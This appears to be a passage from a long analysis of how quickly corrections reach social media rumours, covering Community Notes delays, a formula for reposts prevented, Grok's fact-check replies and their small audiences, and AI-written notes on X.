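Newer figures show little improvement in the typical note's delay. ISD reported a median lag of more than 15 hours in December 2025. Averages are less useful because a few notes on old posts can inflate them. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) gives an average of 65.7 hours for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas put the average at 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

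The one figure from actual disasters is worse than the medians. ISD sampled false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton and found that only 10% had a visible note, with an average delay of 46 hours.

*Better with Experience* (2026), a study of health-related notes, found that the median note took 6 to 7 hours to be proposed and another 6 to 7 hours to get a verdict from raters. An earlier study, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), found 10.4 hours for proposal and 7.2 for rating. Writing may therefore have become faster, while rating time has changed little.

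X has shown that much shorter times are possible. In October 2024 it rebuilt its scoring software under the name Lightning Notes, and Social Media Today quoted the company's best case, a note that went live 18 minutes and 20 seconds after the post. A year later, the median delay ISD found was still over 15 hours, so that record is a poor guide to how long notes usually take.

### What each hour of delay costs

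These findings combine into a formula. Let *e* be the share of later reposts that a note prevents, *h* the repost half-life and *t* the age of the post when the note appears. If reposts halve every *h* hours, the share still to come at time *t* is 2^(−t/h), and so

share of all reposts prevented = e × 2^(−t/h)

With Chuai's published figures, *e* is 0.612 and *h* is 5.75 hours. For a note that appears after two hours,

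2^(−2/5.75) = 0.79, and 0.612 × 0.79 = 0.48

| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Share of all reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 79% | 48% |
| 5.75 hours | 50% | 31% |
| 15 hours | 16% | 10% |
| 18.1 hours | 11% | 7% |

This is a simplification. Using the 6.25-hour half-life instead changes no result by more than two percentage points.

Cutting the delay from 15 hours to two raises the share of reposts prevented by 38 percentage points, and cutting it further to ten minutes adds only 12 more. A newsroom or platform that can reliably correct a post within two hours therefore gets most of the benefit of speed. No correction, however fast, prevents more than 61% of reposts, because some people share the post even when they can see the note.

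Chuai's team made a similar estimate from the actual repost histories of posts that received notes. If every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have been 52.3% lower, a slightly larger reduction than the formula's 48%. For notes appearing after more than 24 hours, the simulated reduction was too small to distinguish from zero.

Under the formula, a note that takes 6.5 hours to write and 6.5 hours to rate appears after 13 hours and prevents about 13% of reposts. If someone could write the note instantly but raters still took 6.5 hours, it would prevent 28%, which is less than half of the ceiling.

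These estimates assume that somebody has the evidence to correct the rumour. The median false rumour in Zubiaga's Twitter study took 14 hours to resolve, and a correction at that point prevents about 11% of the spread. Merseyside Police took 19 hours to deny the false name, and a correction that late prevents 6%. A fast checker can achieve most of the 60% reduction when the rumour is an old video reposted as new, but almost none of it when only an engineer at the scene can settle the claim, as with a rumour about a damaged bridge.

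### Where the formula goes wrong

If the retweet rate halved every 5 hours, as the formula assumes, 89% of retweets would come within the first 16 hours, but Renault's team found 80%. Late notes therefore have more retweets left to prevent than the formula implies. Slaughter's team sorted its notes into four equal groups by speed, which allows a direct test. The last column here uses the 46.1% effect from that study and the midpoint of each range.

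| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Formula's estimate for all reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 21% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 6% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 1% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

Between 12 and 23 hours, the true saving is about twice the formula's estimate. One likely reason is that people tend to write and rate notes on posts that are still circulating, so a post that gets its note on the second day has often kept spreading. Slaughter and colleagues warn that the pattern is an association, as fast and slow notes may go to different kinds of posts. Still, the measured saving falls steeply with delay, and a note in the second group saves only half as much as one in the first.

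A typical delay is also a poor guide to the average saving. Chuai's median note came at 18.1 hours, for which the formula gives a saving of 7%, yet the study's average saving was 14.9%. Early notes raise the average far more than late ones lower it. If one note appears at 4 hours and another at 32, their average delay is 18 hours, but the formula gives savings of 38% and 1%, an average of nearly 20%. Two notes at 18 hours would average 7%. A system that is very fast on some posts and very slow on others can therefore beat one that is uniformly slow, provided it is fast on the posts that spread. There is some sign that X's volunteers manage this, since Renault's team found that highly visible tweets get notes sooner.

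The effect *e* isn't constant either. In the earlier version of the Chuai study, notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post cut later reposts by 68.0%, while those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours cut them by 46.1%. So an earlier note has more reposts left to prevent and also prevents a larger share of them. However, a note takes several hours to reach its full effect. The ten-minute figure is the least certain in the table above because neither study covers notes that early. The earliest note in Chuai's data came at 74 minutes, and Slaughter's method needs at least an hour of a post's history before the note.

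A note's effect also depends on who is sharing the post. Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut reposts by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author, and by 58.6% among those who had. The effect was also weaker for political posts and for posts from verified accounts or accounts with many followers. Slaughter's team found that posts with notes spread through shorter chains of reposts than posts without notes that grew by the same amount, which is consistent with notes having less effect on people close to the author. Notes therefore work least well on loyal followers who get a rumour straight from a famous account, and breaking-news rumours often spread through such accounts.

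#### Copies, screenshots and other platforms

The formula's most serious fault is that it describes only one post. A rumour usually spreads through many, and a note on one doesn't affect the others unless somebody adds it to them too. If the noted post accounts for 40% of a rumour's reposts, a note added after two hours prevents 48% of those, or 19% of the rumour's total. At Southport, a correction under the original LinkedIn post would have missed the screenshots on X, where most people saw the claim.

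When raters approve a note about an image or video, X can show it on other posts with matching media. Text is harder to match because people reword claims. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, tested whether notes from X could work on Bluesky, a smaller rival network. They took 340 text claims that had received helpful notes on posts from one week in May 2026, searched 12.8 million Bluesky posts for repeats, and judged by hand whether each note would help a reader of the Bluesky post. They found at least one match for 140 of the claims. Among those, the median number of matches was three and the highest was 31.

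Copies of a rumour make an early correction less complete, but they also mean that a late one can still be useful. A correction that arrives fifteen hours after the first post may be too late for that post but still early for a copy written on the second day. Of the 916 matching Bluesky posts, 438 (47.8%) appeared after X's raters had approved a note. If Bluesky displayed the note automatically, those posts would carry it from the start, and the rest would wait a median of about twelve and a half hours, no worse than on X.

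Automatic matching introduces its own errors. Arora and colleagues built a system that filters posts by wording, shortlists three notes for each remaining post and uses an AI model to judge whether any applies. In a sample of 186 matches, the note applied in 135, or 72.6%. In the other 51, the system would have put an irrelevant or misleading note under a post. Some errors occur because the note and the post refer to different times, a particular danger in emergencies. A note saying that the temperature in a country today is 47°C rather than 55°C does not answer a later post about a forecast of 55°C. A note that correctly says a bridge is open at noon could be wrong for a post written at six.

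### Sharing, seeing and believing

These studies measure reposts best, but a rumour does its damage through the people who read and believe it. In Slaughter's data, a note cut later reposts by 46.1% but later views by only 13.5%. The average noted post's total views fell by 5.5%, from 2.89 million to 2.73 million.

Together, the two percentages imply that about 1.7 million of those 2.73 million views came before the note appeared, when readers saw the claim uncorrected. The other million or so came with the correction underneath, so the note could still work for those readers even though it didn't keep the post out of their feeds. Posts that were more than 47 hours old when the note appeared went on to get 13.6% more new views and 27% more new replies than the stand-ins. A very late note may revive a claim that people had stopped reading, although the numbers are small and new readers also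 see the note.

Arriving after a rumour weakens a correction's effect on belief less than the repost figures suggest. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after reading and rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

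People who saw the tags after the headlines misjudged 25.3% fewer headlines than the control group, compared with 8.6% fewer for people who saw the tags alongside them. People who saw the tags beforehand misjudged 6.6% more headlines in one experiment and 5.7% fewer in the other. The researchers think a verdict works like feedback on a test. Someone who has already committed to an answer remembers being told it was wrong, while someone told in advance may not read the headline properly.

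The benefit of showing tags after headlines is smaller for false claims alone. On a four-point scale of accuracy, tags shown afterwards lowered belief in false headlines by 0.12 points and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Much of the later tags' advantage came from increasing belief in true headlines. Community Notes only correct posts, so they cannot provide that part of the benefit, though a chatbot could.

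In this experiment, the "after" tag appeared within seconds, on the next screen, and every participant was certain to see it, so the experiment did not test a delay of fifteen hours. A person scrolling past a post in a flood may never see it again. The researchers add that people who scroll without judging what they read might gain less from a later correction, though they also cite learning research in which delayed feedback worked better than immediate feedback. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports another experiment with the same three timings, in which warnings on false stories helped only briefly before partisan bias returned.

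A correction has to arrive within the first few hours to slow a rumour's spread, because sharing dies away on its own. A later correction can still correct false beliefs, but it has to reach the people who saw the claim, and a note under an old post mostly reaches newcomers. One way to reach the original audience is to notify people who shared or commented early, as Meta does. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*, Musk said in July 2026 that X would similarly send direct messages to people who had engaged with a post that later received a note.

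Such messages could make a correction worth sending even after fifteen hours, but only for beliefs that still matter by then. Someone who wrongly believes a migrant carried out an attack may act on it the next evening, so a message that morning comes in time. But an ambulance driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is down needs the correction within minutes.

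## How quickly does a chatbot answer "is this true?", and who sees the answer?

Grok answers a question about a post in a minute or so, faster than any human checker can. But most people ask hours after the post went up, and usually only a few dozen people see the answer. Faster software would not make people ask sooner or bring the answer more readers.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone posts the false video of the collapsed bridge on X at 14:05. At 20:07 a woman who has seen it in her feed and doubts it replies "@grok is this true?" The tag alerts the bot, which reads her question and the post, searches for material and writes an answer. The answer appears at 20:10 as a public reply to her. Anyone on X can read it, but other people find it only if they open the post's thread and scroll down to her question. X displays the answer about 44 times in total.

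People who read a chatbot's answer may not learn where it came from. In *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) used an AI model to classify about 30,000 of Grok's answers from January and February 2026. They found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

The times in the example are medians from *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026). The researchers drew a random sample of Grok's replies from 7 March 2025, when X users could first tag the bot, to 28 May. They traced each reply to the question that prompted it and the post in dispute, which gave them 169,137 pairs of question and reply and 69,157 different posts.

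An AI model then sorted the questions by purpose. About 30,000 of them (17.8%) were requests to verify something. In many of the others, users sought general information, started arguments or made jokes. To check the model, two research assistants labelled 500 pairs. The model's balanced accuracy against their labels was 0.767, where guessing would score 0.5, so some questions counted as verification requests were something else.

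| Event | Median time |
|---|---|
| Someone asks Grok to verify the post | 6.03 hours after the post |
| Grok replies | 2.68 minutes after the question |
| Someone first asks for a Community Note | 7.53 hours after the post |
| Someone writes the first note | 10 hours after the post |
| A note first gains Helpful status | 21 hours after the post |

The rows cover different sets of posts because most posts never received a note. Users requested a note on 7,745 of the 69,157 posts and wrote one on 3,381. A note became visible on 635 (less than 1%). Somebody had asked Grok on 85.7% of those 635 posts before the note became visible.

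### Why an answer in minutes comes hours late

Adding the two medians gives a rough total, though the reply time covers every kind of question and not only requests to verify.

time from post to answer = 6.03 × 60 + 2.68 = 364.5 minutes

Grok accounts for 0.7% of that. An instant reply would have reached the woman at 20:07 instead of 20:10.

People ask when they come across a post, and X shows popular posts to new readers all day. Nobody has measured how long readers hesitate before asking about a claim, though it may be seconds. For the woman, the check took about three minutes, but it came six hours after the rumour was posted. Jokes reach Grok much sooner, at a median of 16 minutes after the post, and small talk at 7, probably because much of it comes from people already in the conversation.

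After six hours, a post has already received just over half of its reposts, based on the repost half-life of 5.75 hours used in the previous section. Views come even sooner. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) cites an older estimate that a post gets half of its impressions (the number of times the platform displays it) within about 79.5 minutes. At that pace, only 4% of views would still be to come after six hours. That figure is too low for the posts that matter most, since the noted posts in Slaughter's data got more than a third of their views after the note appeared.

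The median also doesn't show how soon the first question about a post is asked. A post that prompts a hundred questions may contribute only a few to a random sample, and the first is probably not among them. When a rumour is spreading fast, someone may well ask about it within minutes, which would fit the earlier finding that users dispute almost every misleading post before anyone writes a note. That person gets a quick answer, but most later readers don't see it.

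### Forty-four views

The median Grok reply in the Giessen sample had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 conversations between August and November 2025 and checked each of Grok's replies 48 hours later. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. The people who called Grok had fewer followers than the people who wrote the opening posts, and they called it a median of 7.8 hours after those posts, when most of the attention had probably passed. More than half of the calls came deeper in the thread than a direct reply to the opening post, and questions about truth were more common there than near the top.

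A viral fake can reach far more people than a chatbot's answer about it. Early in the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew over 6.8 million views on X, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). Even a perfect answer from Grok would have reached almost none of those viewers if it had drawn a typical audience.

Once a Community Note is displayed, everyone who sees the post can see the note. In Slaughter's data, that meant about a million views for the average noted post, while the average Grok reply in Mei's data had 147 views.

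1,000,000 ÷ 147 ≈ 6,800

Grok makes up some of this gap by answering questions about far more posts. Wack and Warren studied 36,675 questions about 29,294 posts and found 30,390 answers from Grok. X displayed notes on 968 of the same posts, so there were about 31 answers for every noted post. At 147 views each, 31 answers would get about 4,600 views, compared with a million for a note. These figures mix three samples from different years, and posts that receive notes are unusually popular. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the note would still have more than twenty times the audience.

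Suppose instead that X displayed Grok's answer under the post as soon as the bot wrote it, and that readers responded as they do to a note. The previous section's formula gives the share of all reposts prevented:

answer displayed after 6.07 hours: 0.612 × 2^(−6.07/5.75) = 29%

note displayed after 21 hours: 0.612 × 2^(−21/5.75) = 5%

On these assumptions, most of Grok's speed advantage is lost because so few people see the reply. The calculation also assumes that the answer is right. A small audience limits the harm of a wrong answer as much as the benefit of a correct one.

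### Does asking Grok help or hinder the notes?

Bobek and colleagues describe the chatbot as an early layer that complements Community Notes. In their data, posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to attract a request for a note or to have one displayed. The two systems seem to work independently.

Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou that offers evidence against this view. Zhou and Hou projected Community Notes activity forward from its trend in the three months before Grok's arrival. In the three months after the launch, note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else may have changed at the same time, and Community Notes was already losing momentum. The Giessen analysis cannot settle the matter because every post in it had at least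 one question to Grok. If people across X were giving up on notes because the chatbot was easier, a comparison among those posts could miss it.

If Grok does draw people away from writing and rating notes, that is a bad trade in a crisis. A person who asks the bot gets an answer in a minute. If the same person had helped to write or rate a note, the correction would have come later but might have reached a million people.

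Bobek's team suggests that the questions would be better used to identify which posts need checking. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced a public dashboard that does roughly this, listing the posts that prompt the most English-language requests, along with Grok's typical reply and any Community Notes. Mantzarlis warns strongly against trusting a single Grok answer about breaking news, but considers many "is this true?" replies a good sign that a post may contain viral misinformation.

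Such an alarm would probably do more to increase the number of posts that get notes than to make notes appear sooner. In Wack and Warren's data, the median first note came only half an hour after the first question in the sample, and 45.5% of the posts with a note had one before that question. So when volunteers write a note on a post, they notice the post at about the same time as the doubters. But 84.4% of the doubted posts never got a note of any kind, and a list of what people are asking about could direct volunteers to those posts.

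### What has changed since spring 2025

The Giessen figures come from the bot's first twelve weeks on X, when many people were just trying it out. Later data confirm the general pattern, although Grok has become faster.

| | March to May 2025 | August to November 2025 | January to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Wack and Warren |
| Median time for Grok to reply | 2.68 minutes | not measured | 59 seconds |
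| Median time from start of conversation to question | 5.18 hours | 7.8 hours | not measured |
| Median views of the reply | 44 | 20 | not measured |

In early 2026, the middle half of replies took between 45 and 75 seconds. Getting a reply a minute and a half sooner makes no practical difference when the question comes hours after the post. People asked no sooner in autumn 2025 than in spring, and if anything later. The second row counts all kinds of question, not only requests to verify. The drop from 44 views to 20 is less certain, because the two teams may have counted views at different times after the reply was posted.

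The notes are also still slower than Grok. In the 2026 data, only 5.7% of the posts with a displayed note had the note before the first sampled question, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question.

Use of chatbots for fact-checking has probably grown. Wack and Warren cite a study that counted about 1.56 million English requests for Grok or Perplexity to check a claim from February to September 2025, or roughly 6,500 a day. By March 2026, Mantzarlis put the number of users asking Grok each day in the tens of thousands, though that figure may include other languages. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that fact-checking accounted for only 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

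#### When free users get no answer

Mei and colleagues found replies from Grok to about 62% of the posts that mentioned it. At the time, people who did not pay for X had tighter limits than those who did. Some of the posts may not have been questions, so the share of questions that went unanswered could be smaller than 38%.

On 12 March 2026, the day after Mantzarlis's article appeared, Grok began telling free users that only subscribers could call on it in a thread. Pluboard's *X puts 'Ask Grok' AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reports that the cheapest subscription costs about $8 a month. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, guessed that the company wanted to cut costs or control a troublesome chatbot. The rule has since loosened. Wack and Warren wrote in October that X restricts replies to subscribers at times of high demand.

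All three sets of figures in the table predate this change, so current numbers could be quite different. Fewer people can ask, but X gives paying accounts more prominence, so a typical reply might now get more views.

The exception for busy times is worrying in a crisis, because a bombing or an earthquake is likely to cause the surge in questions that triggers the limit. Free users who can use Grok on an ordinary day could then lose access in the hour after an explosion. It is unclear whether this has happened, because the published timings do not separate emergencies from other days. In the Wack and Warren sample, the category that includes earthquakes, hurricanes and floods has only 322 posts, and it also includes questions about space and wildlife.

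### Answers that only one person sees

X also has a button on each post that opens a private chat with Grok, and free users can still question the bot in its own tab. Only the person asking sees the answer. It can keep that person from passing on a rumour, but other readers of the thread have to ask Grok themselves.

On WhatsApp, private answers are often the only kind available. Fact-checking organisations run *tiplines* there, numbers to which people can forward suspicious messages for checking. Outsiders cannot read a group chat, so fact-checkers learn of a rumour in it only when a member forwards it. Software can then match the message to an existing fact-check and reply at once. If the claim is new, a person still has to check it, and the evidence delay applies here too. The whole process is hard to measure from outside because only the tipline's operator holds the messages, and even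 the operator cannot see when the rumour first entered the group.

A chatbot's answer may reach more people than a reply on X if the person who asked shares it. Someone in a flooded town who pastes the answer into a chat of 200 neighbours could inform more people than the median Grok reply does, and most of those neighbours will have seen the rumour in the same chat.

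## Do AI-written Community Notes appear sooner than human ones?

When someone asks Grok "is this true?" under a post, X also treats the question as a sign that the post may need a correction, and passes the post to programs that write Community Notes. When others write notes on the same post, X's own program usually submits its note first. But readers don't see a note until enough people have rated it, and that wait is about as long for AI notes as for human ones, so any time AI saves comes before the rating begins.

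### How X's Community Writer works

Programs reach Community Notes through X's AI Note Writer API, which lets them fetch flagged posts, submit or delete notes and read the ratings. A new program must first pass a test on its 50 latest trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a scoring model must score enough of them as similar to notes people have rated helpful. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 went on to publish notes for rating, and 19 were still active when Miller and colleagues counted.

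The busiest program, Community Writer, belongs to X. Miller and colleagues work for the company, so they are assessing their own product, but they have published its code and stopped updating it from 2 to 29 June 2026 to measure a stable version. Community Writer uses the same interface as its competitors, under the same limits.

The false video of the collapsed bridge, for example, is posted at 14:05. At 14:14 a viewer asks Grok whether it is genuine, and X adds the post to a *feed*, a running list of flagged posts that Community Writer checks continually. A statistical model then estimates how likely the post is to end up with a Helpful note, using its text, its views and reposts, and the author's record. Community Writer drops posts that score low, and they often do so because too few people will see them for a note to collect enough ratings. A false claim about one flooded street could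 be dropped even if it matters a great deal to the street's residents.

Two versions of the Grok model research each remaining post separately. One is a standard release, and the company trained the other on Community Notes data so that its notes resemble those that people found helpful. Both can search the web and X, and either can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or good sources are missing. Each produces up to three drafts, and a scoring model picks the best.

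Several filters then reject weak drafts. One predicts how people will rate the note. Another compares it with the program's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures to avoid repeating mistakes. A third examines screenshots of the post and of the note's sources. If the note says that the bridge video is old, the source must contain exactly the same footage. In June, Community Writer drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest feed and submitted notes on only 8,981 of them.

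Once volunteers can rate a note, the program checks its ratings every minute. After as few as three ratings, it can delete a note that looks almost certain to fail, so that more volunteers don't spend time rating it.

If the bridge video is old footage, this process could produce a note by about 14:20. If the only proof is the roads authority's photograph, published at 15:50, Community Writer will have nothing to cite on its first attempt. It tries again after 45 minutes, by which time users may have suggested sources, but that would be at about 15:00, still 50 minutes before the photograph is published. The post gets another attempt only if further requests move it into a different feed. Second attempts produced 58 Helpful notes in the four weeks, compared with 946 from first attempts on posts in the largest feed.

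### Early posts or better targets

X sorts flagged posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled that something is wrong. A post normally enters the largest feed first and reaches the smaller ones as requests accumulate.

| Feed | What puts a post there | Posts a day | Median age on arrival | Fastest tenth arrive within | Share of human-written Helpful notes whose posts it contains |
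|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note, strongest demand | 428 | 604 minutes | 125 minutes | 24.3% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 597 minutes | 78 minutes | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 529 minutes | 52 minutes | 70.3% |
| XXL | No request, but one indirect sign, such as a question to Grok | 24,389 | 185 minutes | 9 minutes | 73.4% |

The median question to Grok comes about six hours after the post, but the XXL feed needs only the first one. Half of its posts arrive within about three hours, and a tenth within nine minutes. These posts are a much poorer hunting ground, however. Dividing the last column by the number of posts shows how much more often a post in the Small feed is one that people go on to correct successfully:

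(24.3 ÷ 428) ÷ (73.4 ÷ 24,389) ≈ 19

Waiting for more requests makes a post about nineteen times as likely to be a good target, but takes almost seven hours at the median. X's limits on how many notes a program can write encourage programs to wait. These limits depend on a program's *hit rate*, which is the number of its notes that raters found helpful, minus the number they rejected, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a rate of 20% allows 500, so a program that writes early and misjudges its targets is soon limited to very few notes.

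Community Writer's selection model is largely meant to avoid this trade-off by finding the few good targets in the XXL feed before requests pile up. It only partly succeeds. Excluding second attempts and revisions, just under a quarter of the posts Community Writer wrote on (8,981 of 37,570) came from that feed. The rest came from feeds where the median post was nearly nine hours old or older.

Other programs start even later. They write 64% of their notes from the Small feed and 31% from the Large one, partly because X opens the bigger feeds only to programs with a good record. To use the XXL feed, a program needs at least 100 more Helpful notes than rejected ones in the previous 90 days. If a flood agency launched a note writer on the morning of a flood, the program would first have to pass the entry test, and the posts it could then see would have a median age of ten hours. An organisation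 that wants to use the system in an emergency has to build up its record months beforehand.

### What X reports and what others have counted

In June 2026 the AI program Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes and produced 52% of the Helpful ones, while using 22% of raters' work. When it and at least one other writer proposed notes on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time. That figure includes posts where the only other writers were AI programs, and on those its note came first 95% of the time, so it probably beats human writers less than 60% of the time.

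Writing first is also not the same as appearing first. Miller and colleagues argue that the head start leads to earlier display and more views, and they point out that Community Writer's notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes. Its notes were 52% of the total, so the advantage per note is small:

(55 ÷ 52) ÷ (45 ÷ 48) = 1.13

That is 13% more views per note than everyone else's notes got. Speed may explain the difference, but a program that picks popular posts would get more views even if its notes appeared no earlier.

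The company's most impressive figure is about volume. The number of notes gaining Helpful status each day rose by 86% between the launch of AI writing in September 2025 and September 2026. Miller and colleagues call AI writing additive, meaning that it comes on top of what people write. Their own numbers cast some doubt on this. For every 100 Helpful notes a day before the launch, there were 186 a year later. If Community Writer's share was still 52%, the rest would come to

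186 × 0.48 = 89

On that rough estimate, which applies a June share to a September total, people now produce at least a tenth fewer Helpful notes than before. The true fall would be larger, because the 89 also includes notes by other AI programs. R Street Institute found that human writers still proposed a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026.

Even so, AI has clearly extended coverage. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no human-written note at all. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. Another possibility is that no human would have written a note on the post. In those cases, the AI note is a bigger gain than getting a note a few hours sooner, because the post would otherwise have had none.

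Outsiders have confirmed that AI now writes many of the notes. In November 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, which found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%.

The independent evidence on speed is less favourable to AI. R Street Institute measured the time from a note's creation to when raters' votes first settled its status as helpful or not. Between September 2025 and March 2026, the median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AI notes were slower at the start of that period, but by early 2026 both took about five hours. These figures show that raters don't settle AI notes appreciably faster, but they don't capture whether AI notes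 are written sooner.

### A field test on the same posts

R Street Institute also found that 18.0% of AI notes gained Helpful status, about twice the human rate of 8.9%. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the opposite when they compared AI and human notes on the same posts. Both researchers are at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and don't work for X, but they co-wrote a 2025 proposal for AI notes with X staff.

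Li and Bakker built their own AI note writer and ran it from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The note writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings across the AI and human notes.

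Raters preferred the AI's notes to human ones, but the AI's notes were less likely to be displayed. The AI's advantage was about ten percentage points among raters near the political centre and shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right. Raters more often said the AI's notes had good sources and less often called them argumentative. When they found fault, though, they called the AI's notes unnecessary more often than human ones (36.6% versus 25.7%), often because the program had taken a joke literally.

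| | AI notes, all | Human notes, all | AI notes, matched | Human notes, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of notes | 1,614 | 1,332 | 190 | 215 |
| Median ratings per note | 22 | 51 | 54 | 57 |
| Reached Helpful status | 13.07% | 18.02% | 21.58% | 22.79% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% | 2.11% | 6.05% |
| Median time to Helpful status | 7.38 hours | 5.90 hours | 4.61 hours | 5.55 hours |

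Where a post had both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. A human contributor can write a note as soon as a post looks wrong, whereas the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged it. Raters can see an early note for longer and it collects more ratings, and X's scoring favours notes with many ratings even if those ratings are no more favourable.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, worked out how strong that effect is. X's main scoring model in effect starts every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. Let *k* be the number of real ratings and *r* the average approval in them, after allowing for raters' viewpoints and generosity. Then

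score = r × k ÷ (k + 8.97)

and a note needs a score of at least 0.40. With 51 ratings, the median for human notes in the field test, the average approval has to reach 0.47. With 22, the median for the AI's notes, it has to reach 0.56. The AI's notes therefore had to please their raters about 20% more than the human notes did to earn the same status. With only ten ratings the bar is 0.76. The rule protects X from displaying a note on the strength of a few friendly votes, but it penalises every late note, whoever wrote it.

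Li and Bakker tried to remove the effect of timing in two ways. First, they recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher than the human ones, at 0.21 against 0.18. Second, they compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other (the matched notes in the table). Both received similar numbers of ratings and reached Helpful status about equally often. The AI's notes reached it about an hour sooner, but with only 41 successful AI notes and 49 human ones, that gap could easily be chance. Only 11.8% of the AI's notes had a human note close enough in time to be matched.

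The field test also helps to explain R Street Institute's result. On the posts that Li and Bakker's program wrote about, human notes succeeded 18% of the time, twice the rate for human notes across X. Users had already complained about those posts, so notes on them were more likely to find people willing to rate them. AI programs are limited to such posts, but human writers are not, so some of the AI's apparent advantage in the overall figures must come from the choice of posts rather than better writing.

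### The wait for ratings

Notes on health posts show most clearly how much of the delay comes from writing and how much from rating. *Beyond the Crowd* covers 30,791 such notes written up to 4 August 2025, a month before the first AI writer joined, so its timings are for human-written notes only.

| | From post to first note | From first note to raters' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter within | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
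| Half within | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Three quarters within | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| Nine tenths within | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

The second column covers only notes that got a decision. The other 87.9% never collected the ratings they needed.

AI can shorten the first column dramatically. In *Better with Experience*, a test on health posts that users had already flagged, a program produced a draft in under two minutes on average. But the first column also includes the time before anyone flags the post, and the second is unchanged. Adding R Street Institute's six hours of rating time to the ages in the feed table gives a rough idea of when an AI note appears:

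post from the XXL feed: 3.1 + 6.0 = 9.1 hours

post from the Small feed: 10.1 + 6.0 = 16.1 hours

The health notes took 10.4 + 7.2 = 17.6 hours, so an AI note might save from an hour and a half to more than eight hours. These are rough estimates because they combine medians from different samples. By the formula for late notes given earlier, a note at 9.1 hours prevents about 20% of a post's reposts. Removing the wait for a flag would raise that to 30%, while cutting the rating time from six hours to one would raise it to 37%, so faster rating would now prevent more reposts than faster writing.

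Part of the rating time is fixed. Laprevotte estimates that X takes about 20 minutes to feed new ratings into its scoring software. X then holds a passing note for 30 to 60 minutes before displaying it. Together these delays take about 65 minutes, even if raters agree at once. The 18-minute record that X advertised in October 2024 would be impossible under such a hold.

The rest of the wait depends on volunteers, who soon stop rating, so a note that doesn't qualify on the day of the explosion probably never will. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed X's other main tests but fell short on score. About a third of them (178,783) would have qualified if ratings of the same quality had kept coming. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

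Changing the scoring rule would make the typical note appear only slightly sooner. Laprevotte proposed that X display a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has displayed before. In a replay of 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X had displayed. A random sample of raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's method had chosen. On notes that both methods displayed, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, after Laprevotte added X's 65-minute delay to its times. The mean was 9.3 hours, because X is extremely slow to display some notes. The rule would also make it easier for a few coordinated accounts to get a note displayed. The small median gain suggests that the typical successful note is waiting for people to rate it, whichever formula is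 used.

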